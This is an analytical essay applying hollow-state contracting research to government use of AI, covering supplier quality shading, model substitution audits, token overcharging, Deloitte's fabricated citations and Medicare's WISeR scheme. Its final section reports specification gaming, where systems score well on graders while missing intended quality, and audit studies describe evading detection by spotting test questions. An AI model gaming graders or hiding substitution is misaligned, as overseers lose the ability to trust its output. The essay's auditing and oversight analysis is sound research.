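# Lessons of the hollow state literature for delegating government functions to AI

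## What the hollow state research says and how AI delegation resembles it

A hollow state is a government that funds and is responsible for public services while outside organisations deliver them under contract or grant. Public administration researchers have studied such governments since the early 1990s, and much of the best-known work examines mental health care in the United States. Governments now also practise AI delegation, which means letting AI systems do work that an official or a contractor's employee would otherwise do, from summarising a file to deciding a case. Private firms supply many of these systems. This raises the question of which lessons from contracting out still hold when software does the work, and which depended on the contractor being an organisation of people.

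### The concept and its measure

Terry (2005), in *The Thinning of Administrative Institutions in the Hollow State*, credits Milward, Provan and Else with introducing the term to public administration in 1993. They adapted it from the "hollow corporation", a company that keeps its brand but contracts out production. Milward and Provan (2000), in *Governing the Hollow State*, describe a state that increasingly relies on outside bodies, many of them nonprofits, to provide social services and "generally act in the name of the state". Under this definition, a firm that sells paper to a ministry does not hollow out the state, but a firm that decides which patients get treatment does, because it exercises some of the state's authority. Milward and Provan also asked how this contracting affects the state's legitimacy in the eyes of its citizens, but their research did not answer that question.

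Milward (2014), in *The increasingly hollow state*, measures how hollow a state is by the degrees of separation between the source of taxpayers' money and its use. He argues that the system becomes harder to govern as the degrees of separation increase.

In Arizona's public mental health system, federal Medicaid money changed hands four times to reach the local providers who treated patients. *Department of Health Services, Division of Behavioral Health Services* (Norton, 1996), a performance audit for the state legislature, describes the chain. For a child in Phoenix whose family qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, the money went first to AHCCCS, the state's Medicaid agency. AHCCCS contracted with the state health department, whose behavioural health division contracted with five private nonprofits, each responsible for part of the state. The nonprofits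 subcontracted with 302 local providers, and a therapist at one of them saw the child. The division itself provided no services except at the Arizona State Hospital.

Norton reported that the division could not fully say whether similar clients got similar care in different regions, how long adults waited, or whether treatment helped. Of 1,848 children's records from the Phoenix-area nonprofit, 47 percent lacked a diagnosis. The contracts let the division charge the nonprofits up to $5,000 for failing to report services, but it had never done so. The missing information mattered because a nonprofit received a fixed sum for each Medicaid client in its region, however much care that client used, and could spend what was left over on other things that benefited the system. Norton saw this as a possible incentive to deny care.

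The number of layers probably does not explain all of that. Before 1984, state money reached 125 organisations through more than 20 umbrella agencies. That structure had the same number of layers but far more intermediaries, and according to Norton's audit it led to high administrative costs and limited accountability. Arizona turned to the regional nonprofits to fix these problems. The number of layers could also vary within one programme. *Governance and collaboration* (2010), a study by Milward and colleagues, compared two Arizona networks with similar state contracts. In one, a for-profit firm bought services from a network of agencies. In the other, a nonprofit contracted with four agencies, which either treated clients themselves or used further providers.

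The same basic chain of subcontracts was still in place fourteen years after the audit, according to *Public Behavioral Health Care in Arizona* (2010), from Arizona State University. By 2025, private insurers held contracts with AHCCCS directly, and the federal government was paying about three quarters of the programme's cost (The Copper Courier, 2025).

### Principals, agents and five findings

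Economists describe each link in such a chain as a relation between a principal and an agent. The principal delegates a task to the agent, who knows more about how it is being done. A homeowner who hires a roofer, for example, cannot easily see what lies under the tiles. Problems arise when the two want different things and only the agent can see the work. Moynihan, in *Procurement, Capacity and Sovereignty*, lists the usual results in government contracting: the agent sells more than the principal needs, overcharges or delivers a shoddy product. An organisation in the middle of a chain is both an agent and a principal. Arizona's regional nonprofits were agents of the state and principals to their own providers, so the state relied on reports from nonprofits that relied in turn on their providers' reports.

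Moynihan thinks the model is useful but too narrow. It treats the contractor as a business that wants only money, and it assumes the government is the more powerful party and can replace a contractor it dislikes. He doubts both assumptions for some large technology firms.

In computing, an "AI agent" is software that carries out a series of actions with little or no step-by-step direction. In the economist's sense, the agent in AI delegation is the supplier, meaning any firm between the agency and the system's output, whether it develops the model, hosts it or builds the product around it.

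Milward and Provan's work belongs to a wider literature on contracting out, and five of that literature's findings bear on AI:

- A contractor can save money by lowering aspects of quality that the contract does not specify, and the government may never notice.
- An agency that stops doing a kind of work gradually loses the staff who could specify it, tell good work from bad and choose another course.
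- When several organisations share a task, each can blame another for a failure, and the person who suffers from it may find nobody who has to answer.
- The law reserves some functions for officials, so a government may not hand over everything that a contractor would be willing to do.
- Taking work back, or moving it to another contractor, can cost so much that the threat to do so carries little weight.

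The hollow state literature is not a case against contracting. In *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?*, an opinion article in Government Executive, Milward calls private and nonprofit involvement in public services a good thing that governments can carry too far. He reports that a government can get reasonable performance from both for-profit and nonprofit contractors if the arrangement is reasonably stable, control is fairly centralised between the government and a lead contractor, and there is enough money for the number of people served. He adds that meeting these conditions takes a great deal of forethought.

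This claim is broader than the evidence for it. *Managing the hollow state* (Milward and Provan, 2003) bases its theory of what makes such networks effective on a study of mental health care in four cities and a four-year study of one city's system. Later events in Tucson are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. One of the five nonprofits in Norton's audit ran the system there for two decades, until it lost the contract to a subsidiary of the insurer Centene in 2015. According to the Arizona Daily Star, local agencies then laid off hundreds of staff, and a further reorganisation in October 2018 left millions of dollars in claims unpaid. But the agencies were also facing lower reimbursements, so the case cannot show whether the harm came from losing stability or losing money.

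### How much government already runs on contracts, and how much on AI

Moynihan, citing "some estimates", puts federal procurement at about $750 billion, compared with about $360 billion for federal employees. Procurement covers aircraft and fuel as well as services, and most of it is military, so the comparison needs some care. Even so, contractors are a normal part of American government, and agencies adopting AI already contract out much of their work.

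The best public record of federal AI use is an inventory that agencies must compile every year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 use cases at 41 agencies in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the exact total as 3,611, but it reports 56 agencies and, using a lower count for 2024, growth of 105 percent.

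The growth rate overstates the trend. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 use cases to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects. The total also includes retired systems, and Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the use cases with deployment information were still pilots or earlier. But the inventory also undercounts federal AI use, because it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings's *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* put the potential value of federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion in 2026, of which the Defense Department accounted for about $90 billion. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, more than ten times the 2024 figure.

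Two details strengthen the comparison with the hollow state. Most entries do not identify who built the system, but contractors helped build 72 percent of the deployed systems whose entries do. Some systems are also used in the kind of work that decides people's entitlements. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's use cases, about half its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 systems, and Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, notes that some help process benefits.

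### Four forms of AI delegation

Suppose a woman with a back injury claims a disability benefit. An official has to read her medical file, check it against the rules, make a decision, and write a letter explaining it. AI can be used in this work in four ways, each with its own suppliers.

| Form | What happens to the claim | Who stands behind the output |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted tool | The official asks a general chatbot to summarise the file or draft the letter, then decides | Software vendor, model developer, cloud host |
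| Recommending system | A purpose-built product proposes "grant" or "refuse", and the official confirms or overrides it | Integrator that builds the product, model developer, cloud host |
| AI agent | The system requests missing records, decides, starts the payment and sends the letter | The same firms, plus the makers of the records and payment systems that it operates |
| Agency-run model | Any of the above, on a model that the agency runs itself | The developer that published the model, hardware makers, sometimes an integrator |

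The agency-run model differs from the others in who controls the system, which is separate from how much the system decides. An agency can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and use it for anything from drafting letters to deciding claims.

Consulted tools are probably the most widespread form and the hardest to see in the figures. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, separately from the list of individual use cases. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

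A recommending system and an AI agent are easy to tell apart on paper, but may not be in an understaffed office. An official who confirms every recommendation without opening the file has left the decision to the system, whatever the procedure calls it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the judgement in its title to an IT official at the Agriculture Department. Federal rules label an AI use "high-impact" when its output is the "principal basis" for a decision, but agencies interpret those words differently. According to Brookings, two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security applied the label differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed it from systems whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept it on systems whose output, by its own account, was not the sole basis.

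The suppliers in the table also overlap. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) traces Anthropic's Claude into Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, all of which federal agencies use widely. Government Executive counted 102 inventory entries that run on a version of Copilot and 25 that mention Claude. The Claude count may therefore miss uses that reach the model through another firm's product, and an agency can depend on a developer with which it has no contract.

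Arizona's mental health system widened at each step, from one state agency to five nonprofits to 302 providers, so a bad provider harmed its own clients. The AI supply chain narrows instead, with many agencies buying from a smaller number of integrators, who build on a few models. A fault in one of those models can appear in several agencies at once.

Milward's measure needs some adjustment too. It tracks money, but in the disability case the agency pays the claimant directly, with or without AI, while the judgement on her claim passes through the suppliers. A version of the measure for AI would count the organisations between the office that answers for a decision and the system that shapes it. That seems a fair extension, but Milward's claim that more degrees make a system harder to govern comes from networks of clinics and nonprofits, and it may not apply unchanged to AI.

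### The case for the analogy, and what it has to show

Goodwin and Salem, of the Center for Progressive Reform, make the most direct case that AI continues the hollowing out of the state. They wrote after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. They describe privatisation as a first wave, which replaced public workers with private ones, and AI as a second wave, which "effectively replaces both with privately developed systems".

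They give three reasons to think that this wave carries its own risks to accountability. First, AI can automate a whole process, where earlier products automated only part of one. Second, AI can take over some of the decision itself. Agencies buy it as general "intelligence" rather than for a known purpose, as they would a tank or a database, so they are tempted to hand over a little more each time. People also tend to trust AI recommendations even when they know these may be wrong. Third, policy starts to depend on how an agency configures the system, and agencies settle that largely through procurement, which has few safeguards like the public notice and chance to comment that a new federal regulation normally requires.

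The argument about procurement seems to me the strongest of the three, because it does not depend on how capable the systems are.

It would apply to a mediocre chatbot. The evidence doesn't yet support the claim that AI replaces both kinds of worker, because many federal uses are still pilots. Goodwin and Salem also overstate one contrast between AI and earlier contractors. They write that those contractors, such as the security firm Blackwater in Iraq, worked within relatively defined parameters. But Arizona's regional nonprofits had wide discretion over who got what care, with no agreed standards for what a client should typically receive. In the discretion it involves, AI delegation looks more like the old hollow state than they suggest.

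Milward's favourable conditions include stability and centralised control. Stability is hard to achieve with AI because, as Brookings warns, a pilot that starts today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. Centralised control is weaker when the agency contracts with an integrator, which in turn contracts with the developer. An agency that secured both conditions and paid for enough staff to oversee the system would have some reason, based on this literature, to expect decent results.

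To apply a hollow state finding to AI delegation, an argument has to show that the cause of the finding is present there too, not just that the two settings are similar. For example, agencies lose in-house judgment when staff stop doing the work, whether or not a contractor takes it over. An agency that runs its own model on its own computers could therefore lose that judgment too, even though its chain of suppliers is short.

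Two chains can also look alike even though the cause at work in one is missing from the other. Arizona's nonprofits had a reason to give too little care because they received a fixed sum per client and controlled what they did not spend. An AI supplier on a flat fee is in much the same position, since every extra step of computation on the disability claim costs it money. But a supplier that charges by the amount of text its system processes earns more when the system does more, so it is tempted to sell the agency work the claim does not need.

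## How suppliers can cut the quality of AI services unseen

Quality shading means saving money on quality that the contract leaves open. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why contractors have a reason to do this, with private prisons as its main example. A state can write the number of beds into a contract, but it cannot foresee every situation in which a poorly qualified guard would do harm. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheaper guards, making the prison less safe while still keeping to the contract.

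### The Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model

The model has two people in it: an official who represents the public, and a manager who runs a facility such as a prison. They agree a price for a basic service. The manager can then put effort e into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, and effort i into raising quality. The benefit to the public, B, and the manager's running cost, C, become:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

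C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but loses the public b(e) in quality. Quality improvements are worth β(i), net of what they add to running costs. The manager also bears the cost of effort, e + i. Both people can see these amounts, but neither could prove them to a court, so they cannot put them in an enforceable contract.

Ideally, the manager would keep cutting costs until one more unit of effort gained exactly what it cost, counting the lost quality. Writing c′ and b′ for the extra saving and the extra quality loss from one more unit of effort, the ideal is:

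c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

A private contractor controls the facility and can change how it runs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving and bears none of the lost quality, so he stops later, where:

c′(e) = 1

A public employee needs the official's approval, because the government controls the facility. The two of them bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e), and split it equally, so the employee has to take the lost quality into account. His share shrinks further if the official could replace him and still use part of his idea. The model represents this with λ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the gain depends on keeping him. He stops where:

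(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1

The employee and the contractor both follow their own interests, but they behave differently because only the employee needs permission to cut costs. The employee cuts too little, because he does all the work for at most half of the gain, while the contractor cuts too much.

A numerical example shows how much this can matter. It assumes that effort e saves c(e) = 4√e and lowers quality by b(e) = e, that λ = 1, and that there are no quality improvements. One more unit of effort saves 2/√e and lowers quality by 1. The ideal condition is 2/√e − 1 = 1, so e = 1. The contractor's condition is 2/√e = 1, so e = 4. The employee's condition is ½(2/√e − 1) = 1, so e = 4/9.

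| Who chooses e | Effort | Money saved | Quality lost | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Public employee | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The contractor ends up 4 better off and the public 4 worse off. An official who expected this could offer a lower price, so the public need not lose overall. But the lower price would not restore the quality, and the possible gain of 2 would still be lost.

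The ranking reverses if cost-cutting does little harm. Suppose each unit of effort destroyed only a tenth as much quality. The contractor would still choose e = 4, but the net gain would be 3.6, compared with about 2.8 with the employee.

Contractors also have stronger incentives than employees to improve quality. A contractor who finds an improvement has to negotiate with the government to be paid for it, and gets half of its value. An employee gets less than half unless he is irreplaceable. In the model, contractors therefore always have lower costs, but their quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues think that private provision "arguably" gives both lower costs and higher quality in most cases. The case for keeping work in-house is strongest when cost-cutting badly damages quality and contractors have little advantage in improving it.

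### What an AI supplier can change without asking

For an AI service, the facility is the AI model and the computers that run it. Most agencies that use a commercial AI model reach it through an API, a connection that lets the agency's software send text and receive an answer. The supplier decides what happens between sending and receiving, so it is in the same position as the contractor in the theoretical model.

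Suppose an agency pays a supplier to summarise the medical file of a disability benefit claimant. The supplier could use a smaller model, or store the model's parameters with less precision (quantisation), which saves memory and computing costs. It could also limit how much the model reasons before answering, or send some requests to a cheaper model. In each case the agency would still get a fluent summary. If the summary left out an important scan, the official handling the claim would not know unless she read the file herself.

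Whether secretly changing the model counts as quality shading depends on the contract. If the contract specifies a model, using another is a breach, although the agency may struggle to prove it. If it requires only "AI-assisted summaries", the supplier can change the model without breaching the contract.

Hart and colleagues assume that the official can see the loss of quality but cannot prove it, whereas an agency buying AI may not see it at all. The contractor in their model also has only one customer, while an AI supplier can sell the same model to thousands. A small saving on each query is worth more to such a supplier, but so is an improvement that attracts customers. An agency may therefore also receive upgrades it did not negotiate.

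A supplier can also overcharge without changing the service. Many suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a word or part of one. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a fixed price per token gives suppliers a reason to overstate how many tokens an answer used. They built an algorithm that overcharges customers without raising suspicion and costs less to run than it brings in. Charging by the character would remove this incentive, because customers can count characters themselves.

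Customers are in a weaker position with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most major providers charge for those steps but do not show them in full, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). One request in that paper used 2,624 reasoning tokens. *CoIn* (2025) describes how a supplier could pad the hidden text with repeated or invented material. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) considers a supplier that makes the model write more than it needs to. The token count is then accurate, so checking it would not reveal the problem. These papers show that overcharging is possible and propose ways to catch it, but they are not evidence that any supplier has done it.

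### Testing for a swapped model

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a customer could detect that a supplier had substituted a different model. They tried several tests against suppliers that compress the model, mix in answers from another one or recognise when someone is testing them.

Asking the model what it is did not work. Models usually named their model family at most, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity often defeated the test. A trained text classifier also failed to detect compression. Earlier researchers had used the same method to tell different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed versions of themselves, its accuracy was 48 to 52 percent, about the same as guessing.

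Standard exams were not much more useful. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, one large Llama model scored 78.2 percent and its compressed version 77.8 percent. A supplier could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares a batch of the supplier's answers with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. The test had some success with large models when every answer came from the compressed version. When only a fifth of the answers did, it flagged the supplier about as often as it would flag an honest one.

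The strongest software method compares the probabilities that the model gives to each word. Many suppliers do not release enough of these probabilities, which also vary somewhat with the hardware and software even when the model is the same. The later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable".

That conclusion now looks too strong for some kinds of substitution, because other researchers have since developed better tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) describes a method that uses ordinary user questions, which a supplier would find hard to recognise as a test. The researchers send each question to the supplier once and to their own copy of the model 100 times. They score every answer by how unusual its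 words are for the genuine model, and record where the supplier's answer ranks among the 100. The supplier's answers should be spread evenly over the ranks if it is running the same model, so bunching indicates that something is different.

With 100 questions, the test was good at detecting a completely different model or a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, but worse at detecting compression. Zhu and colleagues varied the compressed model's share of the answers from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test detected heavy compression, to 4 bits per parameter, between 39 and 64 percent of the time. It detected milder 8-bit compression only 5 to 13 percent of the time, and it is designed to give a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. Mild compression may do little harm, but an agency could not use this test to find out whether it does.

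The test also needs a genuine copy of the model to compare with, so it works only for open-weight models. An agency that buys a closed model from its developer has no independent copy.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method for detecting when a supplier swaps only a small share of answers. Honest suppliers also change a model's output, for example by adding a default instruction or adjusting how randomly it picks words, but those changes tend to affect all answers. A partial swap leaves most answers normal and makes a few very unusual, so the method looks for the unusual ones. It detected low rates of substitution with few queries in tests on mixtures of answers that the researchers had created themselves.

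### What auditors have found in live services

Auditors have found many commercial services that behave differently from the model they advertise. The cause is usually unclear.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the batch comparison that Cai and colleagues later examined. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match the developer's published version. In trials on a few live services, Zhu and colleagues' own test flagged Llama 3.2 at both providers tested, but not the Mistral or Gemma models they checked elsewhere. Gao and colleagues' test did flag the Mistral service, but Zhu and colleagues traced most of that difference to a missing space at the start of each answer. A real statistical difference therefore does not necessarily mean that the supplier has substituted a cheaper model.

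Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, ran a much larger survey. He gave 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, simple tasks such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models' answers to such tasks are odd but stable. Qwen3-Max, for instance, answered 42 every time when asked in English. Bruckner repeated ten such tasks in four languages and used the pattern of answers as a fingerprint.

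Bruckner could compare 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the fingerprints were further apart than he would expect for a single model. He set the threshold so that only the most similar 5 percent of comparisons between different models fall below it. That is well below the typical distance between different models, so he overstates the result when he writes that these pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. At least one pair, Cloudflare and Parasail serving a small Llama model, did exceed the typical distance. Bruckner does not accuse anyone of fraud, since updated parameters, authorised compression or caching could explain the differences.

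He also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a fingerprint indistinguishable from that of Qwen3, an open-weight model. An agency that bought such a product might not know whose model it was using, even if the product worked as promised.

The most serious results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that claim to provide models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell them. Of 24 model offerings tested from three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint check. Two of the resellers sold "GPT-5" that looked more like GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open-weight model. But two offerings of Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

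Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent through the resellers, compared with 84 percent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning to save money. They could not confirm this, but if they are right, a customer could receive the correct model and still get much worse answers.

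None of these studies tested a service under a government contract. The resellers are a poor guide to what agencies buy, because most had no identifiable company behind them and their business broke the developers' terms. The other studies are closer to government purchasing because they include established cloud providers. Bruckner's comparison of GPT-4 from OpenAI and from Microsoft's Azure found a larger difference than is usual between two providers of the same model, but it does not show that either company cut quality or that government customers received a different service.

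### When the contractor uses AI to do its own work

An agency can also receive AI output without having bought an AI product. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the department had published the report. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. A corrected version of the report disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model.

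The department had bought a report rather than hours of reading. Under a fixed fee, a consultant who uses AI for some of the reading keeps the saving, while the client bears much of the risk that the work is worse. This is the same incentive as in the Hart model. The case does not show how much labour Deloitte saved or whether it used AI to save money, and careless checking could have produced the same errors.

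It does show that a government department can accept poor AI-assisted work without noticing. Invented references are among the easiest faults to prove. If the AI had missed an important study or written a weak analysis with real citations, Rudge might not have spotted the problem, and the department would have had a weaker claim to a refund.

### Paying suppliers from what they save

A supplier paid a flat fee keeps more money when it spends less on the work. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing a payment scheme that rewards suppliers when the government spends less on patients.

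The scheme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began in six states in January 2026. It covers procedures that Medicare officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for approval before the procedure, or carry it out and face a review before Medicare pays. A different private technology company handles the reviews in each state, with the help of AI.

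*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from the US Government Accountability Office, compares WISeR's payment terms with Medicare's usual ones. Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, while WISeR companies receive a share of the "averted expenses". When a company's review leads to a denied claim, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the company's payment by taking the amount it would have paid for the procedure and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The company gets no such payment when it approves a procedure.

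Critics, including a background paper from the Senate Finance Committee, argue that this gives companies a financial reason to refuse care. CMS has added several safeguards:

- A human clinician has to review every denial, according to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article from November 2026.
- A company gets no payment for refusing a request if the doctor resubmits it and wins approval within 120 days, according to the National Law Review.
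- CMS takes the payment back if a doctor performs the procedure anyway and successfully appeals against the denial.
- Companies that score badly on quality receive less money.

These rules weaken the incentive, but most do not reverse it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's share is 10 percent and it is unsure about a $5,000 procedure. It earns nothing if it approves the procedure, while a denial earns it $500 unless it has to give the money back. Even if a quarter of such denials failed, denying would earn an average of $375 per case, before the cost of the review. Taking back the payment removes the profit from a wrong denial, but it does not make the denial more costly than an approval.

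The quality adjustment could do that, because a poor score can reduce what the company earns on its other cases. The effect depends on the size of the adjustment and on whether CMS notices wrong denials that nobody appeals. If a patient gives up and lives with the pain, the company's score may never reflect that harm.

Early results show that patients are having fewer of these procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent compared with other states, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20 percent. The number of procedures outside the programme did not change significantly. The data also include patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

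The study does not show whether the reviewers made good decisions. Levin-Scherz describes all the targeted procedures as low-value care but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. A careful reviewer would reduce the number of procedures, but so would one who refused too often or made the process so slow that doctors gave up.

The process was slow at first. Hanson reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies in the first three months. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington State, that its denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems and a rushed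 start.

In a survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Cohen (2026) goes further in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, saying that the government's records show widespread delays and denials and contain reports of patient harm. She writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that sued CMS to get those records. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

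Most of the problems in the letters were late decisions, missing paperwork or a web portal that did not open on time. CMS could act on these quickly because it had set deadlines and could check whether the companies met them. A wrong medical decision made on time is much harder to find. The early record is therefore better evidence about the companies' administration than about whether the payment terms distorted their judgement.

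It is also unclear how much of any harm AI would cause. The payment terms would give a company the same reason to refuse care if people did all the reviewing, although AI could make each review cheaper. The programme's future is uncertain too. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen 2026) reports that an attempt to repeal the programme failed in July. According to Hanson, a House committee had voted in June to cut off its funding, and the temporary spending law that left it running expires on December 11, 2026.

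### How far competition, reputation and testing can help

Hart and colleagues recognise that competition can solve the problem in their model. If customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, a contractor who lowers quality has to accept a lower price, so he cuts costs only as far as the ideal. This argument could also apply to AI services, since agencies can choose among several developers.

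Competition protects quality only if customers can judge it. If they see only the price, competition can favour the supplier that cuts quality the most. Paying more may not help either. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and how far its accuracy fell below that of the official service, although 24 offerings are too few to rule out a relation. An agency that discovers a problem may also find it expensive to switch, as the later section on reversing delegation explains.

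Reputation should restrain a large supplier more than an anonymous reseller, because a company that sells to thousands of customers could lose far more from a scandal than it would save by cheating one agency. The clearest signs of substitution in the field came from resellers with little reputation to lose. This supports the idea only weakly, because the researchers used different tests in different markets. Reputation is also a weaker restraint when a supplier can give an innocent explanation for a difference, or when it never promised to keep the service unchanged.

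Repeated testing is more promising, partly because it has become cheap. Bruckner estimates that checking a service with his method takes 240 short queries and costs a few cents at most. Agencies that use the same service could share the results. The method sometimes gives wrong results, so an agency would need to investigate a failed check before accusing a supplier. The agency would also need a trusted version of the model for comparison. For a closed model, that is usually the developer's own service, so the test is better at detecting a dishonest reseller than a developer that quietly changes its own product.

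An agency could get around this by testing the work instead of the identity of the model. For the disability benefit, it could keep a private set of old claims that experienced officials have checked, and mix them in with the real claims each month. The supplier could not prepare for questions it had never seen, and the agency would not need to know which model was answering. But the set would have to be large. With 200 claims, a fall from 90 to 87 percent correct could easily be chance, although a collapse like the one Zhang and colleagues found would be obvious. The agency would also need staff who could determine the right answers.

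An agency could also use the contract to name the model and its settings, and to require the supplier to get consent before changing either. The supplier would then need the agency's approval to cut costs in these ways, as a public employee needs the official's approval in the Hart model. To check compliance, the agency could ask for secure hardware that certifies which model and software are running. Cai and colleagues found that such hardware reduced the amount of text a system could produce by less than 3 percent when it handled 64 requests at once.

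The drawback of this control is that the agency would also have to approve improvements. If approval took a year, the agency could still be using an outdated model after other customers had moved to a better one.

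## How AI systems fall short on quality that nobody measures

The contractor in the Hart model lowers quality because he keeps what he saves. An AI model earns no wage or profit and does not get tired, so it has no reason of its own to skip a page of a medical file. Its supplier might still cut costs, but quality shading would seem to disappear if the supplier were honest or the agency ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

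AI systems have no motive to shirk, but the quality of their work can still suffer. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) examines whether the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory hold for AI, including the assumption that agents are self-interested and will shirk unless someone gives them a reason not to. The paper accepts that AI systems have no intentions, but argues that their output can still depart from what the government wants because of biased training data, errors in the model or a badly defined objective. It calls this mismatch "technically induced rather than motivational". AI researchers call one version of it specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its measure while missing what the designers wanted the measure to capture.

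### Why training favours what a grader can score

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often another AI model or a program, such as one that checks whether computer code passes a set of tests. If the grader doesn't measure some aspect of quality, training does nothing directly to protect it.

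The economists Holmström and Milgrom described a similar problem among employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, and the tasks compete for time, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more test practice and less discussion. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. That conclusion assumes people will do some work on every task without extra pay.

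In AI training, the cause is less a shortage of effort than a correlation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines traits that the reward never mentions, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a small step of training, the equation is:

change in average trait = learning rate × Cov(trait, reward)

The covariance is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to score higher, and negative if they tend to score lower. The paper illustrates this with a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward depended only on the action's quality, but traits that correlated positively with quality still became more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

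Suppose a model reads the whole medical file in half of its attempts at a disability claim, and those attempts score 0.2 lower on average because they are slower. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05, so reading the whole file becomes less common, although nobody intended to discourage it. If the grader checked the answers closely enough for thorough attempts to score higher, thoroughness would become more common. Holmström and Milgrom's model also allows for this, since rewarding one task can encourage another that complements it. Unmeasured quality therefore falls only where it lowers the score.

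In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. They argue that designers cannot write down everything they care about, any more than the parties to a contract can. In their example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward does not account for vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker would walk round it, even if her contract did not mention vases, because she knows what her employer would want. Law and social norms fill the gaps in human contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems need some way to draw on them too.

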